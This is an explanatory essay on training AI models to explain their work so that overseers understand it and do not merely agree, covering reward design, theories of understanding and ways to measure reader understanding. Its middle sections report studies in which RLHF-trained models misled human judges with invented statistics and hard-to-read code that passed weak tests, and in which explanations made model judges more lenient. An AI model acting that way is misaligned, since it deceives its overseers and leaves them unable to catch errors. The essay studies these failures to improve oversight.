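# Training AI models to explain so that overseers understand rather than merely agree

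## What an explanation can do for an overseer

Language models increasingly produce code, analyses and proofs that the people overseeing them could not have produced. Those people often ask the model to explain its work, and they judge the work partly by the explanation. A good explanation may help them judge the next piece of work on their own, or it may only persuade them to accept this one, and the two outcomes look much alike from the outside. Researchers who train models to explain for the sake of oversight want to give people a lasting ability to judge the work themselves.

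### Overseers and rewards

An overseer is a person who must judge an AI system's work, or a weaker model that stands in for such a person in an experiment. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) defines human oversight as the capacity to monitor a complex system, interpret it and intervene when required. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), human overseers are usually domain experts, who can tell whether an output is accurate, or specialists in detecting AI failures. Software developers now do a good deal of oversight too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines how they review the work of software agents, which are programs that write and change code over many steps.

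An overseer who could have done the work can check it by redoing part of it. When the work exceeds their skill, they can accept it on trust, refuse it and lose its value, or learn enough from the explanation to judge it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes the usual hope that explanations help people notice when a system is about to make a bad decision and follow its reasoning when it makes a good one. The researchers had assumed that participants in their study would read every explanation in detail, but the data showed otherwise. Understanding is also useful when there is no error to correct. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that in software development it can help people work out what to ask for next.

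A model's explanations depend on how developers train it. A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then train it with rewards. The model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. An approval reward depends on whether a human or a model judge rates the output highly or accepts it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method that uses this kind of reward. A verifiable reward depends on an automatic check of the final answer, such as running software tests or comparing the answer with the known solution to a math problem.

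An approval reward is higher for explanations that persuade the judge. Under a verifiable reward, a correct answer scores the same whether its explanation is clear, garbled or missing. Neither reward measures what a reader can do after reading the explanation, so a model can score well with text that misleads people or that few of them can follow.

### Five properties of an explanation

Suppose a website lets customers download invoices, and a model has to say whether the following code is safe, meaning that no request can fetch a file from outside the invoice folder.

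```
def get_invoice(name):
    # input sanitised
    path = realpath("/srv/invoices/" + name)
    if not path.startswith("/srv/invoices/"):
        return "refused"
    return read_file(path)
```

In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so an attacker might request `../passwords.txt` to try to get out of the invoice folder. The function `realpath` works out where the path leads, here `/srv/passwords.txt`, and the next line rejects any location that does not begin with the invoice folder. The line starting with `#` is a comment for human readers, which the computer ignores. The code is safe, and a model could explain why in several ways.

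An explanation is *persuasive* if it moves readers to accept the answer. The agreement rate measures this as how often readers accept the model's answer, whether it is right or wrong. For example, "Thousands of companies use this pattern and nobody has reported a breach" might persuade a busy reviewer without giving any reason based on the code.

An explanation is *plausible* if it reads like the reasoning a competent person would give. "The function works out the real location and confirms the folder, so no outside file can leak" is plausible, but a cautious reviewer might find it sensible and still want a test before approving anything. Researchers often treat plausibility and persuasiveness as the same property. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), for example, treats both as being convincing towards the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction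 is correct. Separating them is useful because an experimenter can measure persuasiveness by counting acceptances, while plausibility is a judgement about a text and varies with the judge. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a layperson may find convincing and a doctor may recognise as flawed.

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what it claims to describe. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) applies the word to the process behind a prediction. Suppose the model called the function safe because of the comment "input sanitised", and would have said the same of code with no check in it. The plausible explanation above is then unfaithful as an account of the model's verdict, even though everything in it is true of the code. "I went by the comment"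 would be faithful, but no reviewer should find it convincing. Faithfulness can also concern the answer itself, as when an explanation misdescribes the code by reporting the two steps in the wrong order. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible explanation for the model's real reasoning.

Researchers disagree about how often models explain themselves faithfully. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that they often do, arguing that a model has no access to the process that generated its output and that asking for an explanation may change the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise warns that fluent and persuasive explanations can miss the computations that influenced the output. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026)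 found improvement with scale. It tested explanations that consist of edits to the input meant to change the model's own prediction, and the share that did change it rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This is one kind of faithfulness, but it is weaker than an accurate account of the reasoning, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that small changes in spacing or punctuation can also flip a model's answer.

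An explanation is *checkable* if a weaker verifier can use it to accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones, including those written to deceive. For example, the model might supply a proof that no requested name yields a file outside the folder. It could write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The reviewer still has to make sure that the theorem states the right claim, but can then rely on the result without reading the proof. They may learn nothing that helps with the next function.

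An explanation is *productive of understanding* if it enables the reader to judge further cases. For example, a model might explain a file-path check by writing, "A name can appear to stay inside the folder but lead outside it, so the program has to work out the real location before it compares. The last slash matters too, because without it a neighbouring folder called `/srv/invoices-old` would pass." A reader who understands this can reject another function that compares before working out the real location, and can spot a missing slash in a third. The explanation may still be unfaithful, if the model actually relied on the comment. It may also be less persuasive than a casual assurance, since some readers will balk at code whose safety depends on one character.

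Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case that shows how much helpfulness can differ from the other properties. An explanation system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the right answers, but the highlights have no connection to the model's reasoning. The users would also learn nothing about the task, so their improvement would disappear if the highlights were removed.

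Overseers most need to watch how persuasive an explanation is, because models can write persuasive explanations for false answers. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that models prompted to explain an incorrect answer could make it look correct to both people and model evaluators, often by reframing the question or presenting selected details.

### Understanding as an ability

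A workable definition is that an overseer understands why an answer is right if they can judge new cases of the same kind, spot a wrong step and say what would change the answer.

The definition has a background in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a family of views on which people who grasp how things connect can do things that others cannot. Car mechanics who understand engines, for example, can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Alison Hills, in "Understanding Why" (2016), calls this ability "cognitive control". Someone can accept on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. To understand why giving is right, they must be able to work with that connection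 themselves.

Hills breaks this down into six abilities, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*. Let *p* be the fact that the invoice function is safe, and *q* the reason it is safe, which is that it works out the real location before comparing. A person who understands why *p* can follow someone else's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, infer *p* from *q*, and supply *q* when told *p*. In a related case, where another function is unsafe (*p′*) because it compares first (*q′*), they can also infer *p′* from *q′* and supply *q′* when told *p′*. Hills regards all six as necessary but allows that people can have them to different degrees. Spotting a wrong step is closer to a requirement of the philosopher Kareem Khalifa, who holds that understanding involves a reliable ability to tell good explanations from bad ones.

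None of this requires a feeling of understanding, which the philosopher Henk de Regt argued is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding itself. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter achieves lift when they are badly wrong. Asking readers whether an explanation helped is therefore a poor test of whether they understood it. A favorable answer may even be a bad sign. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users became worse at detecting wrong answers the more convincing they found the explanations.

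One objection is that a person may have the ability without understanding why their answers are right. A chicken-sexer may correctly sort newly hatched chicks by sex but be unable to give any reason for their choices. Several philosophers would call this knowledge but not understanding. A code reviewer could learn to approve any function in which `realpath` appears above `startswith`, and would do well until someone left the trailing slash off the path prefix. Asking the reviewer to find a planted error, or to say what would make the code unsafe, catches some of these cases, though a reviewer who has memorised enough patterns might still pass.

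Christoph Kelp imagines the reverse case, an agent who knows everything about a subject, including how it all connects, but never draws an inference. Most people would say that this agent understands. A defender of the ability view can reply that the agent has the ability but doesn't use it. That seems right, but it doesn't help anyone running a test, because tests measure only what people do. A reader who is tired, or who sees how the code works but can't put it into words, will score lower than their understanding warrants.

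Khalifa and Emily Sullivan object on other grounds, arguing that ordinary knowledge also involves abilities, so abilities cannot be what makes understanding special. An overseer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the abilities are worth having whichever side is right.

A traveller can learn that a train arrives at 4:15 by hearing it from someone who knows. Myles Burnyeat held that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer in this way, and a teacher can explain diabetes well while the students still don't understand it as the teacher does. Stephen Grimm replies that understanding can pass quite directly when the hearer already has the right concepts, as when a colleague who arrives late explains why by saying "traffic". If Grimm is right, the same explanation can help one overseer understand and merely persuade another, and a score based only on the text won't reflect the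 difference.

### Experts who do not care about the truth

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early statement of the oversight problem in *Human arguments and AI control*, a blog post preserved on Arbital. He considers judging an action by how good a person would think it was after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. The explanations would come from AI systems trained to make them compelling. The person would then have to tell good actions from bad using text that training had selected for its power to convince, without assuming that the systems were honest or well-meaning.

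Christiano thought the AI systems of the time were unsuitable for studying this, so he proposed using people instead. In his setup, a group of experts must inform a user who barely understands their field. For example, physicists might help an undergraduate predict the result of a new high-energy experiment. The experts don't care about the user or the truth. The user has little time, and the field requires background knowledge and unfamiliar abstractions, but the user still wants to decide nearly as well as the experts would if they cared. The user controls only the experts' incentives, much as developers control a model's training. One simple scheme is to ask one expert for a recommendation and another for the case against it, then reward whichever is more persuasive. A trial would need a few experts, an ignorant judge and a hard question, and Christiano suggested sessions of two to eight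 hours.

He also saw that the analogy might make the method look better than it is. Human experts may follow the norms of civil discussion even when breaking them would be to their advantage, and they may not be very good at deception. AI systems may think in much less familiar ways, which worried him more than the gap in ability.

Christiano's post measures success by the quality of the decision at hand. A user could meet that standard through a well-designed contest between experts and still know no more about the subject than before. The user would probably learn something, since he expects the explanations to rest on unfamiliar concepts that need explaining in turn, but his standard does not require that learning to last. Lasting understanding is helpful but unnecessary if the contest's incentives reliably bring out the truth. But if they can fail without anyone noticing, an overseer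 who has learned something about the field has at least some chance of catching the failure.

### Articulacy as a safety target

Models now routinely explain their work, but people often complain that they cannot follow the explanations. The 2026 LessWrong post *superhuman articulacy as an llm safety target* argues that fixing this would make AI safer. Its author, who uses coding agents, collected phrases such as "3-submission backtest budget" that made no sense to him even in context. The post attributes communication failures to a lack of articulacy or truthfulness. Articulacy is the capability to communicate precisely and readably. Truthfulness is the propensity to report accurately what the model has seen, to look for more information when that would help, and not to misreport in pursuit of another goal.

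The post claims three benefits for articulacy. First, articulate models could help with scalable oversight, the effort to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily evaluate, by reporting to people on what other models are doing. Second, articulacy would delay handoff, the point at which human oversight becomes the bottleneck in a field and people leave the work to AI. Third, it would make bad communication a stronger sign of untruthfulness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 reports mislead their readers, 18 because they are poorly written and 2 because they are untruthful. One misleading report in ten is then untruthful. If better writing reduced the 18 to 2, half of the misleading reports would be untruthful.

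To reach that goal, the post proposes public evaluations that grade models' writing against rubrics. One commenter objects that the failures that matter for safety occur when the truth differs from what the user will accept. In those cases, a model can state either the unwelcome truth or a welcome falsehood clearly, and both could score well on a rubric for clarity. The commenter adds that such a test would reward whichever version "goes down easier".

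The reply doesn't undermine the distinction between articulacy and truthfulness, because the post deliberately sets truthfulness aside. But it seriously weakens the rubric and, to a lesser extent, the third claim. In the example with invented numbers, a misleading report counts as evidence only if someone notices that it is misleading, and readers are least likely to notice a falsehood that is clear and welcome. The post itself acknowledges that work on articulacy might advance superhuman persuasion.

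A score based on the reader's later judgements would separate the two cases better. A clear but false account of why the invoice code is safe should lead the reader to make mistakes on the next function, which graders can catch if they know the right answer there. The choice of reader also matters. Another commenter on the post advises against having a strong model practise its explanations on a weak one, because weak models misunderstand things differently from people who lack context.

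## How ordinary training rewards shape explanations

Two common training rewards, one for approval and one for correct answers, change how models explain themselves, though neither measures understanding. Training for approval can favour text that hides errors. When training rewards only the answer, other pressures, such as a penalty on length, can shape the wording.

### How approval can rise without correctness

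Suppose a model answers questions about long documents, and a judge with a few minutes per question accepts or rejects each answer. The model is right half the time. The judge accepts 90% of its right answers and, because some errors are hard to spot, 30% of its wrong ones. The agreement rate is therefore 60%.

During training, the model writes many answers to each question, and some happen to include a quotation that seems to support the answer. The judge has no time to look the quotations up and accepts 60% of the wrong answers that contain one. Answers with quotations therefore score above average, and the training algorithm makes them more common. Once every answer contains a quotation, the agreement rate is 75%, but the model is still right only half the time. The recovery rate, which is how often readers reject a wrong answer, has dropped from 70% to 40%.

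The model could also have raised its reward by getting more answers right, but without the quotations it would have had to go from 50% to 75% correct to gain the same 15 points. Training favours whichever improvement is easier to find, and on hard questions that is likely to be adding quotations, even if the model has no intention to deceive anyone.

Having people score every training answer would take too long, so developers usually collect a sample of human judgements and use it to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would judge new answers. The reward model reproduces weaknesses in people's judgement and adds mistakes of its own.

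### An experiment with human judges, and a dispute about it

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for the time.

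For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot, people had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

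They then paid people to judge answers from before and after training, with more money for correct judgements. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

| Task and training reward | Change in agreement rate | Wrong answers accepted | Mistaken judgements overall |
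|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. The figures for wrong answers accepted come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift toward errors on trickier questions can't explain them. The evaluators didn't get lazier either, since they used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those written before training.

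In the reading task, the trained models invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative. They also argued consistently for wrong answers, whereas an untrained model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other. When writing programs, the trained models produced code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on tests, which the programs were good at passing. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its cleaner structure made the error easier to find.

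Wen and colleagues presented all this as a result of standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. In the reading task, the reward model didn't see the passage at all. The code also cut each passage to 482 tokens during training, so the model usually could not have worked out the right answer and could do little except guess and sound convincing.

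The critics reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they truncated the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall during training as it had in their replication of the original. Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in practice, and that a reward model without the passage is a fair stand-in for people who have no time to read it.

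The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models by default. It doesn't undermine the finding that the trained models' answers misled people, since the critics did not repeat the human evaluation. They also tested only one of the three setups. More importantly for oversight, they gave the passage back to the model and the reward model at the same time. Overseers usually face a model that has evidence they can't check, and neither experiment isolates that case.

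### Explanations and model judges

Developers often use a model as the judge, without giving it a correct answer to compare against. Explanations can mislead these judges too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang et al., 2026) tested 14 judges that take both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-step scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The images included medical scans, charts, and pictures paired with questions that can lead models to describe things that aren't there.

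The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, all from GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers varied only the text that came with each answer. The table averages results across the 14 judges. Its accuracy column follows from the two rejection rates and the mix of right and wrong answers.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 58% |
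| Ordinary reasoning, written along with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% | 56% |
| Plain explanation, written afterwards | 29.7% | 12.6% | 57% |
| Deliberate persuasion, using 41 techniques | 29.9% | 12.6% | 57% |
| Vacuous text that would fit any question | 45.5% | 25.1% | 59% |
| Mismatched reasoning from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | 61% |

The vacuous text controls for the mere presence of an explanation. It refers to "key visual elements" and careful analysis without mentioning anything in the image. It made judges slightly more likely to reject answers, so adding an explanation isn't enough to win acceptance. The mismatched reasoning comes from another question in the same field, so it has the style and vocabulary of a real explanation but doesn't support the answer. With this reasoning, judges rejected far more answers, including over half of the right ones. Together the controls suggest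 that judges read the explanation and notice whether it supports the answer, though they are much worse at noticing whether it fits the image.

Accuracy hardly moves when a plausible explanation appears, because judges accept more wrong answers and more right answers at once. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two things that could be going on. *Discriminability* is how well a judge tells right from wrong, and the *criterion* is how much it takes to make the judge accept. If *W* is the share of wrong answers rejected and *R* the share of right answers rejected, then

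discriminability = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*)

criterion = ½ [*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)]

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A judge that becomes more lenient with everything has a lower criterion and the same discriminability. That is roughly what happened: plain explanations lowered the average criterion by 0.39, while the change in discriminability was too small to distinguish from zero.

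A model in training can earn more reward for explaining its answers simply because explanations make graders more lenient. In this experiment, adding a plain explanation raised the share of answers accepted from about two-thirds to 78%, although the answers themselves were unchanged. Adding rhetoric made little further difference. Threats and dense factual argument worked about equally well, and neither did much better than a plain explanation. Filtering out flattery and emotional appeals would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

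The judges were not especially strong. Their own accuracy on the questions ranged from 38% to 74%, and Cai and colleagues ran them with as little reasoning as each system allowed. The effect was largest in the open models, and two of the six proprietary ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. But skill at the task did not fully protect judges. On a separate set of easy questions, which they answered with 93% accuracy, persuasive explanations still cut the rejection rate for deliberately wrong answers from 84% to about 77%. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, but the effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for one model to a slight loss for another.

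*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports an experiment that Cai and colleagues did not run, in which researchers trained a model against a judge that had no reference answers. Training made the model's errors more convincing without making the model more correct. Using several judges gave little protection. A panel of models from three families, which accepted an answer only if every member agreed, still passed 55% of the wrong answers that had fooled the original judge. Training directly against the panel didn't help either.

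A stricter judge accepts fewer wrong answers but can teach a model to withhold answers it knows. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), judges at their default setting taught a model 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions by accepting and so rewarding them. Raising the bar for acceptance cut this to about one, but the model then withheld 20 to 44 known answers per 100 new questions. The judges also shared many blind spots, so when one rejected a right answer, most of the others usually did too. Strictness again shifts the judge's criterion, this time toward rejection, without helping it tell right from wrong.

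Human judges may be even easier to sway, given how persuasive current models are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models arguing for policy positions in live text conversations moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. In a separate test, the models raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

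The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the models can supply. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When a model was limited to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters, who by then had practised against it. The models' advantage was also larger with people who knew less about the issue. The study measured opinions on policy rather than judgements of whether work was correct, but an overseer who knows little about a field and reads long, fact-filled explanations from a model is in a similar position.

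### When only the answer counts

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness alone. This worked well for programs, where evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. In the reading task, the reward depended on the choice of answer and not on the argument for it. The model chose the right answer more often, but its arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to mark themselves as unsure.

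An obvious remedy is to reward approval only when the answer is also correct. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer would then get no reward, at least on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. But two convincing explanations of a right answer would still get the same reward, even if only one prepared the reader for the next problem.

Training that doesn't reward the explanation has led to unconvincing arguments, and it may also have led to the dense style that many users of recent models complain about. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for linguistic features that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty.

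| Feature | Example | Why it can be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequences | "verified red" | Readers slow down at words they did not expect |
| Long dependencies | a subject many words away from its verb | Readers must hold the first word in memory |
| Relative clauses without "that" | "the book the professor wrote" | The word order is less usual and a cue is missing |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | Readers must work out which nouns belong together |
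| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" | Readers may have to reinterpret the word |
| Lifeless subjects with verbs for living things | "this asymmetry bites" | Subject and verb do not fit at first reading |

The researchers studied nine frontier or near-frontier models: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Each held ten casual conversations, fixed bugs in five software projects while discussing them with a simulated user, and wrote 70 school essays. Five small open models served as a comparison. For human writing, they used film subtitles, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American school students.

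All nine larger models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs for living things. In conversation, most also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that". The first two comparisons are weaker than they sound because they rest on the school essays alone. The researchers had no human baseline for those measures in chat and coding, and it would be surprising if frontier models wrote as predictably as school students.

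The researchers' other comparison avoids this problem by machine-translating every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which keeps the meaning roughly constant but changes the wording. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model could have expressed the same content without it. In the larger models, rare sequences, nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that" mostly became rarer. Clauses with "that" became more common, which suggests that the models leave out optional words.

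Machine translation tends to make any text more conventional, so some of this drop would probably occur with human writing too. But text from the small Llama models changed much less under the same treatment, so translation alone can't explain the result. The researchers could also compare successive stages of training in the Olmo family. The effects on word sequences grew from the base model to the instruction-following model and again to the reasoning model, where they were as large as in the frontier models.

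By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons across the difficulty measures and settings, and in eight of them the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Clark and colleagues could not see how Anthropic trained either model, so the cause is unknown. Still, the result suggests that training affects readability and that more capable models need not write densely.

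### What a length penalty does to sentences

Clark and colleagues suspect that the dense style comes from training on mathematics and code. Correct answers earn the reward there, and a limited context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, favours brevity. They could not test this on a frontier model, so they trained a small one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The reward was

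*R* = *c* × *f* − λ*n*

where *c* is 1 if the sentence describes the event correctly and 0 if not, *f* is 1 or 0 depending on whether the format is right, *n* is the number of tokens, and λ sets the size of the length penalty.

"She knew the answer was wrong" and "She knew that the answer was wrong" are both correct, but the second is one token longer. If λ is 0.03, the shorter sentence gets 0.03 more reward. The algorithm samples 16 sentences for each description and compares each one's reward with the group's average. When all 16 are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, so training moves the model toward the shorter wording.

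Developers often add a second penalty, of strength β, that discourages a model from drifting away from its original behaviour. In theory, training should then settle where

log odds of the shorter wording = original log odds + λΔ / β

with Δ as the number of tokens saved. Suppose the model originally chose each wording half the time, and β is 0.04, as in the experiment. Saving one token with λ at 0.01 would raise the share of short wordings to about 56%. With λ at 0.1, it would reach 92%.

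The trained models behaved much as this predicts. With the penalty on drift, the preference for short wordings rose gradually with λ. Without the drift penalty, any length penalty made the model leave out "that" over 98% of the time in the sentence types it was trained on. People vary this choice with context, and are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

With no penalty on length or drift, the preference for short wordings ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. A reward for correctness alone left the choice of wording to chance. That may be the more general lesson for explanations, since it doesn't depend on whether developers penalise length.

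The model also dropped "that" after "sure" and "so", which were not part of the training task. Transfer to unrelated constructions was much weaker. It appeared in only one of four, where the model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", and only without the penalty on drift. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a small model's grammar. A frontier model trained on many tasks at once is a very different case, and Clark and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

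### Whether the writing is harder to read

Clark and colleagues did not test whether readers found the texts in their study harder to understand. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to doing so by estimating reading times. They trained a model on eye-tracking recordings to predict how long readers spend on each word, then applied it to 496 news articles and to GPT-5.6 Terra's rewrites of them.

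The predicted reading time per word was 1.6% higher for the rewrites, which used longer and less common words. But the rewrites were also shorter, so the predicted time for a whole article was 1.2% lower. Both effects are small, and no one timed actual readers of the rewrites. The prediction model's typical error on a text was about 15 milliseconds per word, several times the average difference of 3.5 milliseconds. Averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces random error but would not remove a bias in the model's predictions for AI writing.

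Words in the rewrites were also 6.5% more predictable in context than words in the original articles, on the study's measure. Clark and colleagues found more unexpected word sequences in AI text, but they scored each word from only the two before it, using statistics from human writing. Cekini and colleagues used a neural language model that takes in much more of the preceding text, and a phrase that is unusual in general can be easy to predict from the paragraph before it. The material also differed. The rewrites had human-written news articles to follow, whereas Clark and colleagues found the strongest effects in long conversations and coding sessions, and weaker ones in essays that models wrote from a single prompt.

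No single feature seems to make an AI response hard to understand. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money and health with ChatGPT and Gemini in 2025. They looked for signs of trouble, such as users repeating a request or asking for clarification after a misunderstanding. Length, readability and variety of vocabulary were not consistently related to these signs. Varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated requests when responses were short, but the link weakened as responses grew longer. Users who were trying to learn something showed signs of trouble more often than average, and users looking up a simple fact showed them less often.

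Penalising long words or long sentences would be a crude way to make explanations clearer. Rewarding models for fewer follow-up questions would be risky. Users ask for clarification only when they notice that they are confused, so someone who has accepted a fluent but wrong explanation has no reason to ask.

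## Testing whether readers judge new cases better

To distinguish readers who understand an explanation from those it has only persuaded, an experimenter needs cases with known answers, including some the model gets wrong, and must test how well readers do after the model's help is removed. Few studies of AI explanations do all of this.

### Six measures

The table orders the usual measures by how much they establish about understanding, weakest first.

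| Measure | What the experimenter records | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rated clarity | How clear or helpful readers find the explanation | Whether they understood it |
| Agreement rate | How often readers accept the model's answer | Whether they would accept a wrong answer as readily |
| Accuracy with the model present | How often readers end up with the right answer | Whether they judged well or the model was usually right |
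| Recovery rate | How often readers reject the model's wrong answers | Whether they could do it without the explanation |
| Unaided accuracy on new cases | How often readers judge correctly with neither answer nor explanation in view | Whether the ability will last |
| Unaided accuracy after a delay | The same, weeks or months later | Whether it extends to other kinds of case |

A high recovery rate means little unless readers also accept right answers, because a reader who rejects every answer catches every error. Trust questionnaires belong with the clarity ratings, since they don't measure what readers do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats reliance as a behavior and trust as an attitude. People can rely on a system they don't trust because it saves them time or effort.

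New cases usually test near transfer, meaning they need the same method as the explained cases but differ in numbers or story. For the invoice function, a new case might be a function that serves profile photos from another folder and compares the path before working out the real location. A reader who spots that flaw could still miss an unsafe database query.

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes a more demanding delayed test. Months after practice, people must accept, reject or withhold judgement on claims about topics they did not practise, and they must notice for themselves which rule of evidence applies. The paper presents a theory and simulations but no human data, and human studies of this kind are rare. In one that Trattner cites, a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, conversations with an AI improved people's judgements of claims at the time, but their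 unaided accuracy on new claims fell over the course of the study. The study had no comparison group, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall.

### Why readers' own reports mislead

Keil's helicopter example illustrates what he and fellow psychologist Leonid Rozenblit called, in 2002, the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People believe they could explain how something works in more depth than they really can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again.

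People rated their understanding of how things work higher before they tried to explain it than afterwards. They also overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or cooking procedures. Knowing why a piece of code is safe is much more like knowing how a zipper works than knowing a capital city, so reviewers probably overestimate how well they understand the code's safety too.

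One likely cause is that people answer an easier question than the one they face. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, a reviewer who knows what a function is for may feel that they know why it is safe. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also credit themselves with knowledge that they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* points out that learners seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains things to them.

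An experimenter could get less inflated ratings by asking readers to attempt an explanation before they rate their own understanding, but then it makes more sense to score the explanations.

### Two explanations compared

In an invented example, a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One group of readers sees persuasive explanations (type P), and another sees explanations that build understanding (type U). The readers accept or reject each answer, and rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. Without the model's help, both groups also judge 100 cases beforehand and 100 new cases afterwards.

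| | Explanation P | Explanation U |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 of 20 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Agreement rate | 94% | 80% |
| Correct judgements with the model present | 78 | 84 |
| Recovery rate | 10% | 60% |
| Correct judgements alone, before | 60 | 60 |
| Correct judgements alone, after | 60 | 72 |

A developer who chose by agreement rate would pick P. But someone who accepted every answer without looking would be correct 80 times, slightly more often than P's readers.

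Accuracy with the model present favours U here, but only because the model makes enough mistakes. If the model is right on a share *p* of cases, then

accuracy with P = 0.95*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*)

accuracy with U = 0.90*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*)

and the two are equal when *p* is about 0.91. With a model that is right 95% of the time, P's readers would score about 91% and U's about 89%, although P's readers would still miss nine errors in ten. So as models improve, this measure can start to favour the explanations that do least to help people catch mistakes.

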